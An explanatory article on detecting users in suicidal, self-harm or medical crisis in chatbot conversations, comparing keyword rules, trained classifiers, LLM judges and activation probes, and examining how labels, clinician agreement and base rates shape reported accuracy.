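# Detecting users in crisis from a chatbot's internal activations or with external conversation classifiers

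## What a crisis detector must find and how it is scored

People tell chatbots about suicidal thoughts, self-injury and frightening physical symptoms, and some are in danger as they type. A crisis detector is software that looks for these conversations so that the chatbot's operator can act, for instance by showing a helpline number or passing the conversation to a human reviewer. A crisis here means that a user may soon come to serious harm through suicide, self-harm or a medical emergency. A detector can look for signs of crisis in the text of the conversation or in the activations, the internal numbers that the chatbot's language model computes as it processes that text. Most detectors learn from examples that someone has labelled, and researchers also score them against labels, so an accuracy figure is only as reliable as the labels used to calculate it.

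### One exchange, four detectors

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to help word a note to a landlord. The user writes that the flat is nearly empty, that a sister has agreed to keep the dog, and that "after Sunday it won't be anyone's problem." The chatbot asks whether the user is moving, and the user answers, "Sort of." This user could be preparing to die or leaving a bad tenancy.

A keyword system checks the text against a list of words, phrases or rules. Nothing in the exchange is likely to be on such a list, so the system would not flag it. But it would flag a user who wrote that the morning commute "makes me want to kill myself".

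An external classifier is a separate model that takes the text and returns a score, say 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. The operator picks a threshold, and the system flags any text that scores above it. Whether the dog and the deadline raise the score depends largely on whether the training examples contained anything similar.

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to assess whether a conversation shows risk. It can connect the empty flat, the rehomed dog and the deadline, and give a reason for its verdict. It can also mistake an ordinary house move for a sign of risk, and the operator pays to run a second language model on the conversation.

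A probe takes in no words at all. The chatbot's language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer recomputes every list using the lists of the tokens before it, so by the later layers the numbers for "Sunday" can carry information about the dog and the flat. These lists are the activations. A simple probe takes one list *h* from one layer, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

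score = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *w* is the set of weights, *b* is a constant and σ is the squeezing function. Training chooses *w* and *b* so that labelled crisis messages score high and harmless ones score low. No choice of weights can distinguish a suicidal user from one who is moving house unless the model's activations separate the two. If they do, the probe may detect the difference even when neither the user nor the chatbot has mentioned suicide.

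### The targets and their lookalikes

Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life, with or without a plan or any intent to act. In *CRADLE Bench* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025), mental health professionals labeled Reddit posts and graded ideation with the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS), a widely used set of structured questions. A wish to die without a plan, preparation or clear intent counts as passive ideation. Explicit intent, a method or preparation makes it active. A person may have a plan but not intend to act on it, or intend to act before having a plan. One post came from an 18-year-old who was about to lose a place to stay and wrote, "I don't know if I'll do it". The professionals labeled this passive because the writer gave no method or plan, while GPT-5 labeled it active.

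Non-suicidal self-injury is deliberate injury, such as cutting or burning, without the intention to die. According to *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2025), people often use it to relieve emotional pain or to feel in control. The paper lists six kinds of mental health crisis and, like *CRADLE Bench*, separates self-injury from suicidal ideation. *Detection of Suicidal Risk on Social Media* (2025) instead uses a single class for explicit suicidal expression combined with either a plan or self-harming behaviour. Schemes also classify hopelessness differently. *Between Help and Harm* treats it as a form of suicidal ideation, while *Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues* (2025), which adapts World Health Organization guides, has a separate class for despair that mentions neither suicide nor self-harm. A detector that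 flags a hopeless sentence as suicidal ideation can therefore be correct on one dataset and wrong on the other.

Medical emergencies need their own definition because the mental health label sets barely cover them. A user may describe warning signs of a stroke, such as a drooping face, a weak arm or slurred speech that began an hour ago, and ask only whether they slept badly. An overdose needs urgent medical help whether it was an accident or a suicide attempt. *CRADLE Bench* covers seven kinds of crisis, including domestic violence and child abuse, but no medical emergencies. *Between Help and Harm* comes closest by including substance withdrawal and anxiety crisis. One of its sample messages for an anxiety crisis, "I can't breathe and my chest is tight", could also come from someone having a heart attack. Good results on suicide data are therefore weak evidence that a detector would catch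 a stroke.

Much of what people write about death and injury is not a crisis, though some of it closely resembles one. Past crises are the hardest case. Byun and colleagues marked every crisis label as ongoing or past. Of the 670 labels on their test posts, 275 were ongoing, 209 were past and 186 were "no crisis". *A Benchmark Suite of Reddit-Derived Datasets for Mental Health Detection* (2026) instead counts any discussion of past attempts as suicidal ideation. Past attempts still matter clinically. The nurses' rating scale that Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) applied to chats from a German youth helpline in *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* gives a previous attempt triple weight. But a user who describes an attempt from ten years ago needs a different response from one who describes an attempt tonight.

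Posts expressing worry about someone else can also resemble posts by people in crisis. *CRADLE Bench* leaves such posts unlabelled. *Characterization of Time-variant and Time-invariant Assessment of Suicidality on Reddit using C-SSRS* (2021) uses data that puts people who mention a divorce or a relative's suicide while comforting others in a separate class, because they would be false positives in a count of people at risk. An operator may still want to help a user whose friend has just taken an overdose, but these datasets have no label for that situation.

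A novelist's draft, a student's essay on suicide rates and the phrase "I'm dying of embarrassment" all share vocabulary with real disclosures. The clinicians who labelled *CRADLE Bench* left out general statements and withheld a label when in doubt. In one post about medication withdrawal, the writer mentioned having been afraid of harming themselves. The clinicians labelled it "no crisis", but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 both labelled it past self-harm. A detector therefore loses marks on this test for flagging doubtful posts, even though an operator might well prefer it to flag them.

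### Scoring a detector

Imagine a detector that reads 1,000 conversations, 20 of which contain a real crisis.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real crisis | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the detector flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. Machine-learning papers call it recall or true positive rate. The false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that the detector flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Clinical papers often give specificity instead, which is 100% minus the false positive rate. Precision is the share of flags that are real cases, here 18 of 67, or 27%. Some papers combine precision and sensitivity into F1, their harmonic mean, which is 0.41 here. Accuracy is a poor guide because a detector that never flagged anything would be right 98% of the time.

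The base rate is how common real cases are in everything the detector reads, here 2%. It ties the other figures together:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

If the base rate drops to 2 in 1,000 while sensitivity and the false positive rate stay the same, precision falls from 27% to about 3.5%. Many test sets don't show this effect because researchers balance them. Thomas and colleagues, for example, picked 25 helpline cases from each of four risk levels. Signs of crisis are much rarer in real chatbot traffic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal ideation or intent.

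All the figures in the table are for one threshold. A lower threshold would catch more real cases and flag more harmless ones. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) describes the detector across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen real case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The example has 20 × 980 = 19,600 such pairs, and an AUROC of 0.95 would mean that the real case scores higher in 18,620 of them. Because AUROC compares one real case with one harmless case at a time, it does not depend on the base rate, and a detector with an excellent AUROC can still send reviewers far more false alarms than real cases.

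### Where the labels come from

The easiest way to label a post is by the forum it came from. *A Comparative Analysis of Transformer and LSTM Models for Detecting Suicidal Ideation* (2024) collected 37,821 Reddit posts and labeled all 18,566 from the forum r/SuicideWatch suicidal and the rest, from forums on subjects such as social anxiety, bipolar disorder and geopolitics, non-suicidal. *A Benchmark Suite of Reddit-Derived Datasets for Mental Health Detection* also describes 37,821 posts from the same forums, but reports that two coders annotated every post. Comparing results on Reddit data therefore requires checking how the posts were labeled in each case.

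*Detecting Early and Implicit Suicidal Ideation via Longitudinal and Information Environment Signals* (2025) provides a check on labeling posts by forum. Two psychologists read the posting histories of 150 r/SuicideWatch users and found that 84% of their first posts in the forum explicitly disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or an acute personal crisis. About one in six first posts would therefore be labeled suicidal without containing an explicit disclosure. The paper did not measure how often suicidal people post in the "non-suicidal" forums. A classifier trained on forum labels may also learn a forum's habits, such as how people greet one another, and treat them as signs of danger.

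Crowd workers and students can label posts by reading each one. Experts and crowd workers both rated posts in the University of Maryland's Reddit suicidality dataset on a four-point risk scale, and the experts were more consistent. In *Detection of Suicidal Risk on Social Media*, one faculty member and four undergraduates, all in computer science, labelled 2,499 posts using criteria that psychologists had validated.

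Researchers increasingly use other models to label the data. Byun and colleagues had clinicians label 1,020 posts for development and testing, then labelled the training posts by a vote among GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The vote matched the clinicians' full set of labels on 84.5% of the test posts. This may slightly overstate the models' accuracy, because a psychologist reviewed the original human label, and could change it, where GPT and Claude had disagreed with it (131 of the 600 test posts). The psychologist did not review mistakes that the humans and the models shared.

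Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues went further and used a model to label all 2,046 messages in their test set. They started with twelve public datasets, but found many errors in a sample of the existing labels and discarded all the labels. They chose GPT-4o mini as the labeller because it agreed best with four human experts on a smaller set. A high score on this test set means that a detector agrees with GPT-4o mini's labels, so the score is useful only to the extent that those labels are correct.

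With simulated users, the instruction that produced a conversation can serve as its label, but the conversation may not match the instruction. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, prompted language models to play users at set levels of suicide risk. Clinicians who read the conversations picked the intended level in 71.6% of 208 ratings. When they picked a different level, it was nearly always lower.

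All of these labels rate expressed risk, and none records what happened to the person afterwards. *An ensemble deep learning technique for detecting suicidal ideation from posts* (2021) points out that the Maryland dataset contains no health records, outcomes or even self-report questionnaires to check its ratings against. The nurses' scale that Thomas and colleagues used counts risk factors and gives no probability of suicide. Even trained clinicians predicted suicide risk only slightly better than chance in earlier work cited by Torino, Delvecchio and colleagues (2026) in *Comparing structured versus unstructured suicide risk assessment across health professionals*. So a detector with 90% sensitivity finds 90% of the messages that raters called risky, but that figure does not measure how many deaths or injuries it would have anticipated.

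### How far clinicians agree about risk

When two experts disagree about a message, a detector will be wrong according to one of them. Researchers usually measure agreement between experts with a statistic that corrects for chance. The best known is Cohen's kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement). A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Fleiss' kappa, Krippendorff's alpha and Gwet's AC1 also correct for chance but make different assumptions, so small differences between their values mean little.

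Two further studies provide figures for risk ratings. Holley, Daly and colleagues (*Evaluating Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT) models for suicide risk assessment*, 2025) gave five clinicians synthetic journal entries but no rating protocol. Kolochowski, Kreckeler and colleagues (*Reliability of Suicide Risk Estimates*, 2024) gave 256 psychotherapists and psychology students short written case descriptions. The Maryland figures come from *How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas* (2022).

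| Source | What the raters read | Raters | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues | 100 real helpline case histories | 4 psychologists | alpha 0.91 (low risk), 0.67 (moderate), 0.63 (high), 0.76 (very high) |
| *How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas* | Posts by 242 Reddit users | 4 experts | alpha 0.81 |
| Same dataset | Posts by 863 Reddit users | Crowd workers | alpha 0.55 |
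| *Characterization of Time-variant and Time-invariant Assessment of Suicidality on Reddit using C-SSRS* | Posts by 500 Reddit users | 4 psychiatrists | 0.79 in pairs, 0.69 as a group |
| Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues | 206 messages (type of crisis) | 4 experts | kappa 0.55 |
| Holley and colleagues | 125 synthetic journal entries | 5 clinicians | kappa 0.54 |
| Kolochowski and colleagues | 24 case descriptions | Psychotherapists | AC1 0.44 |
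| Same study | 24 case descriptions | Psychology students | AC1 0.35 |

Only the first row comes from real crisis conversations, all with girls and young women aged 14 to 25 on one German service.

Raters disagree most about cases in the middle of the scale. Raters in the helpline study agreed most on low-risk cases, and Kolochowski and colleagues found the most agreement on "low" and "extreme". Clinicians seem to know when a case is hard to rate. In the journal study, kappa was 1.0 on the 21 entries where the raters' average confidence was high, 0.63 on the 62 where it was moderate, and 0.12 on the 42 where it was low. Clinicians also sometimes disagree with their own earlier ratings. When psychotherapists rated the same case descriptions again two weeks later, the AC1 between their first and second ratings was only 0.59.

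A shared rubric probably helps raters agree. In *Beyond the Flag* (2026), three raters applied the same four-level scale and reached kappas of 0.94 to 0.96. The sample was only 20 posts, though, and the kappas were weighted, so near misses counted as small errors. Torino and colleagues have published a protocol for a randomized study testing whether five minutes of training and the C-SSRS improve agreement between raters, but it contains no results yet.

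Kappa can be low for a rare category even when raters almost always agree, because agreement that the label does not apply counts for little in kappa. In the third round of double labelling for *CRADLE Bench*, kappa for past active ideation was 0.00 while AC1 was 0.98. The raters had agreed on almost all of the 60 posts, mostly that the label did not apply. They agreed perfectly on ongoing active ideation, and kappa for ongoing passive ideation was 0.92. These results are encouraging for the distinction that matters most, though they also come from only 60 posts.

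Evaluators should therefore score clear and contested cases separately. A single sensitivity figure counts all misses the same, but missing a message that every clinician called high risk is a failure, while missing one on which they split three to two may be a defensible reading.

### How far clinicians agree about responses

OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists judge whether model responses to serious mental health conversations were desirable, and they agreed 71 to 77% of the time. This frequently quoted figure does not directly measure how reliable crisis labels are, because the raters were grading the chatbot's response, not the user's danger. It is also raw agreement, which includes matches that occur by chance. If half of the responses were desirable and raters guessed, they would match 50% of the time, and 71 to 77% would correspond to a kappa of roughly 0.42 to 0.54.

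In other studies, clinicians' agreement on chatbot responses varies widely. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) reports that in early work on VERA-MH, an automated safety test for chatbots, clinicians' ratings matched 36% to 48% of the time, depending on the aspect of the response. With a later rubric, training and regular check-ins, the six clinicians in the study by Bentley and colleagues reached an alpha of 0.77. In 63 of their 229 remaining disagreements, one clinician saw best practice where another saw a high potential for harm.

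Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, re-analysed clinicians' ratings from an earlier study and found an average kappa of 0.733 across five questions about each response. Agreement ranged from 0.64 on whether the chatbot had directly recognised the risk to 0.82 on whether it had named a specific resource such as a hotline.

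## Building a detector that reads the text

A detector that reads the text can be a keyword system, a trained classifier or an LLM judge. Keyword systems cost almost nothing to run, and LLM judges cost the most. The more expensive designs can make better use of context, such as whether a user is joking or talking about someone else, but they still often misread it.

### Keyword systems

Researchers have used computers to count psychologically telling words since the 1960s, when a project called the General Inquirer sorted thousands of words by theme (Low, Mair and colleagues, *Text Psychometrics*, 2026). A list of crisis terms works similarly. A developer, ideally with a clinician, lists words and phrases that people in crisis use, and the software flags any message that contains one. The system needs no training examples and runs on any computer.

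A plain list also flags denials, so many systems add a negation rule. *A Novel Technique to Identify Intimate Partner Violence in a Hospital Setting* (2022) describes a simple rule that marks every word after a negation word as negated, until it reaches a stopping point such as a full stop. In "Patient denies drug, alcohol use and intimate partner violence," the rule marks everything from "denies" to the full stop, so "violence" no longer counts as a match.

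Suppose a chatbot's list contains "kill myself", "suicide", "suicidal", "self-harm" and "overdose". Its negation rule runs from words such as "not" and "can't" to the next punctuation mark. Here is how the system would handle five invented messages:

| Message | Meaning | List alone | List with negation rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't do this anymore I want to kill myself" | Disclosure | Flag (right) | No flag (wrong) |
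| "been thinking about unaliving myself again" | Disclosure in slang | No flag (wrong) | No flag (wrong) |
| "tripped in front of the whole class, want to kill myself lol" | Joke | Flag (wrong) | Flag (wrong) |
| "I'm not suicidal, just worn out" | Denial | Flag (wrong) | No flag (right) |
| "my friend sent me a suicide message and she won't reply" | Worry about a friend | Flag (wrong person) | Flag (wrong person) |

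The negation rule correctly excludes the denial but misses the first disclosure, because the writer left out the punctuation that would have ended the negation. Adding "unaliving" to the list would catch messages like the second until the slang changes. No added term can distinguish the joke from a real disclosure that uses the same words. In the last message the friend is the one at risk, so a reply that treats the user as suicidal would be mistaken, though the user may well need urgent advice.

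Keyword systems make the same kinds of mistake on real records. *Screening pregnant women for suicidal behavior in electronic medical records* (2018) searched clinical notes and found that only 30% of the women it flagged were suicidal according to their charts. Most of the false alarms involved negation. Clinicians often wrote "suicidal behavior: denied", which the negation software, built on intensive care summaries, did not recognise. *Optimizing the Use of Electronic Health Records to Identify High-Risk Psychosocial Determinants* (2017) found that the search term "depression" matched every screening questionnaire and preformatted note containing the word, including those of patients who had said they were not depressed. In *Automatic Extraction of Mental Health Disorders From Domestic Violence Police Narratives* (2018), the rules classified a woman who "had cut herself" on broken glass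 as having a mental health disorder. A third of that system's misses came from phrasings its developers had not seen. Professionals wrote all of these records, and chatbot users are likely to spell and punctuate less consistently.

### Red-flag rules

Medical triage rules are based on warning signs rather than particular words. A drooping face means a possible stroke, whatever the patient thinks is wrong. These rules suit a triage call because a nurse can ask about each sign in turn. In a chat, software has to find the signs in whatever the user types. For example, "My coffee keeps running out of one side of my mouth" describes a drooping face without using any word likely to be on a list of stroke terms.

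One solution is to have a language model answer fixed questions about the conversation, then apply rules to its answers. Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026) tested this for mental health in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*. Two trainee clinical psychologists settled the rules, and Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, answered the questions. The system treats any of four signals as a crisis: a direct indication, a spike in acute distress, a mention of lethal means or a question about medication quantities. The chatbot's reply must then include a resource such as 988, the US crisis line. When the model can't determine an answer, the system assumes the more dangerous one.

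Because of that caution, the crisis-resource check fired wrongly on 39 of 81 exchanges that had not broken the rule. It also missed 2 of the 13 that had. After the team revised the rules and reworded the questions, the share of replies that the system blocked on 500 borderline health prompts rose from 6% to 16%. The main cause was a narrower definition of acute distress, which left the model unable to give a clear answer on 56 prompts, and the system treated all 56 as crises. The developers could trace this to a single question, which they could not have done with a plain classifier. The rules cover no physical symptoms, so the results are little evidence of how the system would handle strokes or heart attacks.

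### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples which patterns of language are associated with risk. It first turns the text into numbers. An older method, TF-IDF, gives each word a number that is higher if the word is frequent in the message and lower if it is common across messages in general. This method ignores word order. Newer classifiers use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent the meaning of a passage. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists, so the list for "unaliving myself" can be close to the one for "killing myself" if the slang appeared in the model's training data.

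The second step is to train the classifier. In the simplest version, the developer fits weights to the embeddings, using the same formula as the probe described earlier but with an embedding of the text in place of the chatbot's activations. The developer can instead fine-tune a whole language model, adjusting its weights until its outputs match the labels. Once trained, the classifier scores each new message, and the score is compared with the operator's threshold.

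Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues (2026), in *MindGuard*, trained their classifiers on simulated conversations because real crisis conversations are scarce and private. They wrote roughly 300 scenarios with clinical experts and had one language model play the patient and another the therapist. The model GLM-4.6 then labelled each patient message five times, and they kept the majority label. This produced 5,812 labelled messages, 38% of them unsafe, which the team used to fine-tune classifiers with 4 and 8 billion parameters. GLM-4.6 could read the whole conversation when labelling, but the classifiers have to judge each message using only the conversation up to that point.

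Larger classifiers cost more to run. A model with billions of parameters usually needs a graphics processor, while ROOST's *Mila's Suicide Prevention Guardrail* describes a classifier small enough to run on an ordinary processor. This classifier checks the chatbot's replies for encouragement of suicide, not the user's messages. It found about 89% of the cases in a small handmade set of indirect and coded examples.

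#### Results on suicide and self-harm text

Finding talk of suicide is much easier than working out what the writer means by it. Qadir, Alsoubai and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Casual From Critical*, trained classifiers on private Instagram messages donated by people aged 13 to 21. The best one separated messages about self-harm or suicide from other messages with 99% accuracy, which fell to 88% when the researchers removed the obvious keywords. They then used it to sort messages into writers' disclosures about themselves, talk about someone else, and jokes or exaggeration. It was 89% accurate overall but found only 73% of the writers' disclosures about themselves, rising to 79% when the surrounding 15 to 20 messages were included. In a breakdown of 83 errors, 39 were real disclosures that the classifier had labeled as jokes. The paper gives conflicting counts for how many conversations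 belonged to each group, so these figures are approximate.

Many operators use a general moderation model, which screens for self-harm along with hate, violence and other banned content. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested two such models alongside a filter, in fact an LLM judge, from their own company, Verily. They tested them on 1,800 simulated messages and 794 human-written ones from an NVIDIA safety dataset. Farinhas and colleagues tested their classifier and two general safety models on 1,134 messages from psychologists who played patients in conversations with a chatbot.

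| Detector | Test messages | Base rate | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindGuard 8B | Psychologists playing patients | 3.7% | 90% | 3.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Same | 3.7% | 90% | 6.6% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | Same | 3.7% | 90% | 8.4% |
| OpenAI moderation | Simulated | 50% | 42% | 0.1% |
| OpenAI moderation | NVIDIA dataset | about 50% | 88% | 10% |
| NVIDIA NeMo guardrail | Simulated | 50% | 76% | 24% |
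| NVIDIA NeMo guardrail | NVIDIA dataset | about 50% | 91% | 11% |
| Verily filter (LLM judge) | Simulated | 50% | 99% | 0.8% |
| Verily filter (LLM judge) | NVIDIA dataset | about 50% | 98% | 14% |

For the first three rows, the researchers set each threshold to reach 90% sensitivity and compared false alarms. At a base rate of 3.7%, about 53% of MindGuard's flags would be real cases, compared with 34% for Llama Guard. MindGuard's AUROC was 0.982 and Llama Guard's was 0.970. But the test contained only about 42 unsafe messages, and roughly half concerned harm to other people. MindGuard was also trained to treat passive ideation as safe if the user has strong protective factors, so an operator who wants to catch all suicidal ideation would need different training labels.

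OpenAI's 42% is low partly because the simulated crises include neglect and psychosis, which its model was not designed to find. But the model also found only 68% of the suicide messages and 70% of the self-harm messages, even though 91% of all the crisis messages in the set were explicit. NVIDIA's guardrail found 76% and 84%, but it also flagged a quarter of the harmless messages.

False alarm rates depend heavily on which harmless messages the researchers chose. OpenAI's model flagged one of the 900 harmless simulated messages, which were about topics such as appointments, insurance and laboratory results, but it flagged about one in ten harmless messages in the NVIDIA dataset. Nelson and colleagues projected that if 0.5% of messages were crises, 68% of the model's flags would be real crises based on the simulated results, but only 4% based on the NVIDIA results. A test set with no jokes,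 fiction or talk of past crises can therefore make a detector look far more precise than it will be in use.

Text classifiers can also miss rare categories. *Beyond the Flag* trained a TF-IDF classifier on 516 posts from r/SuicideWatch that a psychiatrist had graded at four levels of severity. Its accuracy was 57%, the second highest in the study, but it never predicted the "ideation" level, which had only 54 examples. OpenAI's moderation scores were biased towards the most severe level, suicide attempts. They misclassified 69 of the 123 posts at the next level down, which covers planning and access to means, as attempts. A moderation score is therefore a poor guide to how urgently someone needs help.

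### LLM judges

An LLM judge needs written instructions instead of training examples. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues used a typical instruction for their labelling. It tells the model to act as a mental health expert and provides a rubric made up of a definition and examples for each of six kinds of crisis, plus "no crisis". The model must then choose the one label that fits best and briefly explain the choice, in a fixed format that software can read.

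A single label gives the operator no threshold to adjust. The developer can ask the judge for a severity grade, or run it several times and count the votes. With some models, the developer can also use the probability the model assigned to the word "unsafe", which is how Farinhas and colleagues scored the classifiers in their comparison.

Repeated runs can show that a judge is consistent, but not that it is right. Lyu and colleagues compared their rule system with a judge built on the same Llama model. When the model always chose its most likely next word, the judge gave identical verdicts in three runs on 294 conversations. When they allowed some randomness, 30 outcomes changed. But even the version without randomness called for a crisis resource in 55 of 65 replies that already contained one. When asked separately whether those 55 replies contained a resource, the same model identified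 a resource in 54.

In *Beyond the Flag*, the judge built on Claude Haiku 4.5 cost $1.05 per 1,000 posts and took about half a second per post. That delay matters if the chatbot has to wait for the result before it replies. Some operators reduce the cost with a cascade, in which a cheap classifier passes possible cases to a slower language model. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) describes this setup for the mental health chatbot Ash.

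#### Judges against clinicians

Verily's filter did best in the comparison above, with 99% sensitivity and under 1% false alarms on the simulated messages. But these were easy cases, and the two clinicians who labelled them agreed far more than clinicians usually do on suicide risk (kappa 0.99). The filter flagged 14% of the harmless messages in the human-written set.

Grading severity is harder. *Beyond the Flag* gave several models a prompt that defined the four levels. It scored them by macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for each level and so counts rare levels as heavily as common ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.56, while the best method using OpenAI's moderation scores reached 0.40. No method did well on the ideation level, where F1 ranged from 0.15 to 0.32. One psychiatrist wrote the rubric and the prompt and graded every post, so the prompted models may have done better partly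 because their prompt reflected the grader's own views.

Paying more did not help on these posts. Claude Fable 5, a larger model at $7.13 per 1,000 posts, scored 0.52, and a majority vote of three models scored 0.54. Having Haiku write out its reasoning first tripled the cost and lowered its score to 0.44. But on a second dataset of 405 single sentences written by clinicians, reasoning raised Haiku's accuracy from 72% to 77%. The paper suggests that reasoning helps with short, ambiguous statements but makes the model follow the rubric less closely on long, rambling ones. Chatbot messages include both kinds, so an operator would have to test the effect of reasoning on its own traffic.

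Judges also raise false alarms. Lyu and colleagues' judge flagged 23 of the 81 exchanges that broke no rule, compared with 39 for the rule system. Each missed 2 of the 13 real violations. The judge was an older open model, and a current one might do better.

It is less clear how much the wording of the instruction matters. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists sensitivity to prompts among the main unsolved problems in using language models for psychological assessment. But three versions of the clinical prompt in *Beyond the Flag* gave scores within about 0.02 of one another on the same model. All three spelled out what to look for, which may matter more than the exact phrasing. A chatbot with no such instruction can miss a possible sign of suicidal thinking. When Keskin entered 60 short clinical vignettes into Gemini 2.5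 Flash as ordinary messages, it answered "I wonder about death lately, but not how or when it would happen" with an account of the biology and culture of dying. This was one notable failure in a small pilot, which looked at how a chatbot replied rather than how a model judged the message when asked to assess it.

### From social media posts to chatbot conversations

Much of the research on detecting suicide risk uses public posts, mainly from Reddit and X, because they are easy to collect. A detector's results will probably change when it reads chatbot conversations instead, for several reasons.

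People posting on Reddit usually have to explain their situation to strangers, and *Beyond the Flag* deliberately kept only posts with enough text to judge on their own. A chatbot user can spread the same information over many short messages, as in the landlord example, where "Sort of" is meaningless without the question before it. Nearly every post on r/SuicideWatch is about suicide, while a general chatbot also receives homework, computer code and crime fiction. A classifier trained to rank posts within a crisis forum may therefore have had no training in distinguishing suicidal users from people writing fiction.

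Some clues also come from other people. In Qadir and colleagues' Instagram data, a friend's "No don't kill yourself" helped the classifier recognise a serious disclosure, and a burst of laughter helped it recognise a joke. A chatbot's replies are a weaker clue, because a chatbot that has missed the danger will answer as if nothing were wrong. Patterns from real crisis conversations between people may not transfer well to chatbot conversations either. Low and colleagues found that texters who wrote more than their counsellor were more likely to need an emergency service, but that pattern could easily disappear with chatbots, which tend to write long answers whatever the user's state.

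*Beyond the Flag* shows the size of the problem because it tested one detector, OpenAI's moderation scores, on two kinds of text. The scores separated high-risk from low-risk Reddit posts with an F1 of 0.86. On the clinicians' single sentences, F1 fell to between 0.40 and 0.43 because too many low-risk sentences were scored as severe. F1 also depends on the mix of cases, which may explain part of the drop. The sentences were not simply harder to grade, since the prompted language models agreed with the clinicians' grades better on them than on the Reddit posts.

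Neither set contains chatbot conversations, and the paper describes transfer to them as untested. The MindGuard test set is closer because its messages come from real exchanges with a chatbot, but the people typing were psychologists playing a role. An operator can use published scores to decide which detectors to try, but it needs a labelled sample of conversations from its own service to learn how many crises a detector will miss and how many false alarms it will raise.

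## Building a probe that reads the model's activations

A probe learns from labelled examples, as a text classifier does, but its input is the chatbot's activations. The developer has to decide which activations to use and how to combine them. The most detailed accounts of how to do this come from tasks related to crisis detection. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built probes to detect conversations in which a bad answer could cause serious harm. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings shaped the misuse probes that Google now runs in its Gemini chatbot.

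### Examples and activations

The developer first needs labelled conversations. As with text classifiers, a language model often has to write them, and flaws in what it writes can ruin the probe. McKenzie and colleagues first asked GPT-4o directly for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, but a few words gave away which were which. They then had GPT-4o invent situations and write messages for each one in varied tones, lengths, languages and styles. GPT-4o also rated the stakes of every message from 1 to 10, and its own confidence on the same scale. The team dropped messages with stakes of 4 to 7 or confidence below 8. They also used a simple word-count classifier to find and remove messages that were easy to classify from words such as "minor" or "trivial".

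Dropping the ambiguous messages makes the labels more reliable but removes the hardest cases to judge. McKenzie and colleagues filtered their test sets this way, so their probes probably perform better on those tests than they would in use. Losing these cases would matter more for suicide risk, because clinicians disagree most about cases in the middle of the scale.

The harmless examples should be chosen as carefully as the dangerous ones. Kramár and colleagues included questions that security experts had picked for their resemblance to attacks, such as a request to explain how a well-known data breach worked. For a crisis probe, the harmless examples should include the lookalikes described earlier, such as jokes and mentions of past crises. They should also include messages from people who are depressed but not suicidal, or the probe may learn to detect sadness instead of crisis.

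Next, the developer runs each conversation through the chatbot's model and saves the activations. It has to be the same model that the probe will monitor, because activations mean different things in different models. The files get large quickly. Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, computes 3,072 numbers for each token at each of its 28 layers. A conversation of 2,000 tokens produces about 6 million numbers per layer and 172 million in total. Some prompts in the Gemini project were about a million tokens long, and training on such long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

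The developer also has to decide when the probe reads the activations. If it reads them at the end of the user's message, the operator can act before the chatbot replies. Reading them at the end of the reply gives the probe more information, but the operator can then act only after the chatbot has written its reply.

### Training the weights

With *a* for one token's list of activations, the formula for the linear probe described earlier is:

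*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Real lists contain thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Take *a* = (0.8, −0.2, 1.1), *w* = (1.5, 0.5, 1.0) and *b* = −1.2:

*w* · *a* + *b* = (1.5 × 0.8) + (0.5 × −0.2) + (1.0 × 1.1) − 1.2 = 1.0

*p* = σ(1.0) ≈ 0.73

Training adjusts *w* and *b* to reduce a penalty called cross-entropy loss, which is −ln *p* if the message is a real crisis and −ln(1 − *p*) if it is harmless. Here it would be 0.31 for a crisis and 1.31 for a harmless message, so the penalty is much larger for a confident mistake than for a confident correct answer. Each training step adds a small multiple of (*y* − *p*) × *a* to *w* and the same multiple of (*y* − *p*) to *b*, where *y* is 1 for a crisis and 0 otherwise. If this message is a crisis and the multiple is 0.1, *w* becomes about (1.52, 0.49, 1.03), *b* becomes −1.17 and the score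 rises to 0.75. The software repeats this over all the examples until the total penalty stops falling.

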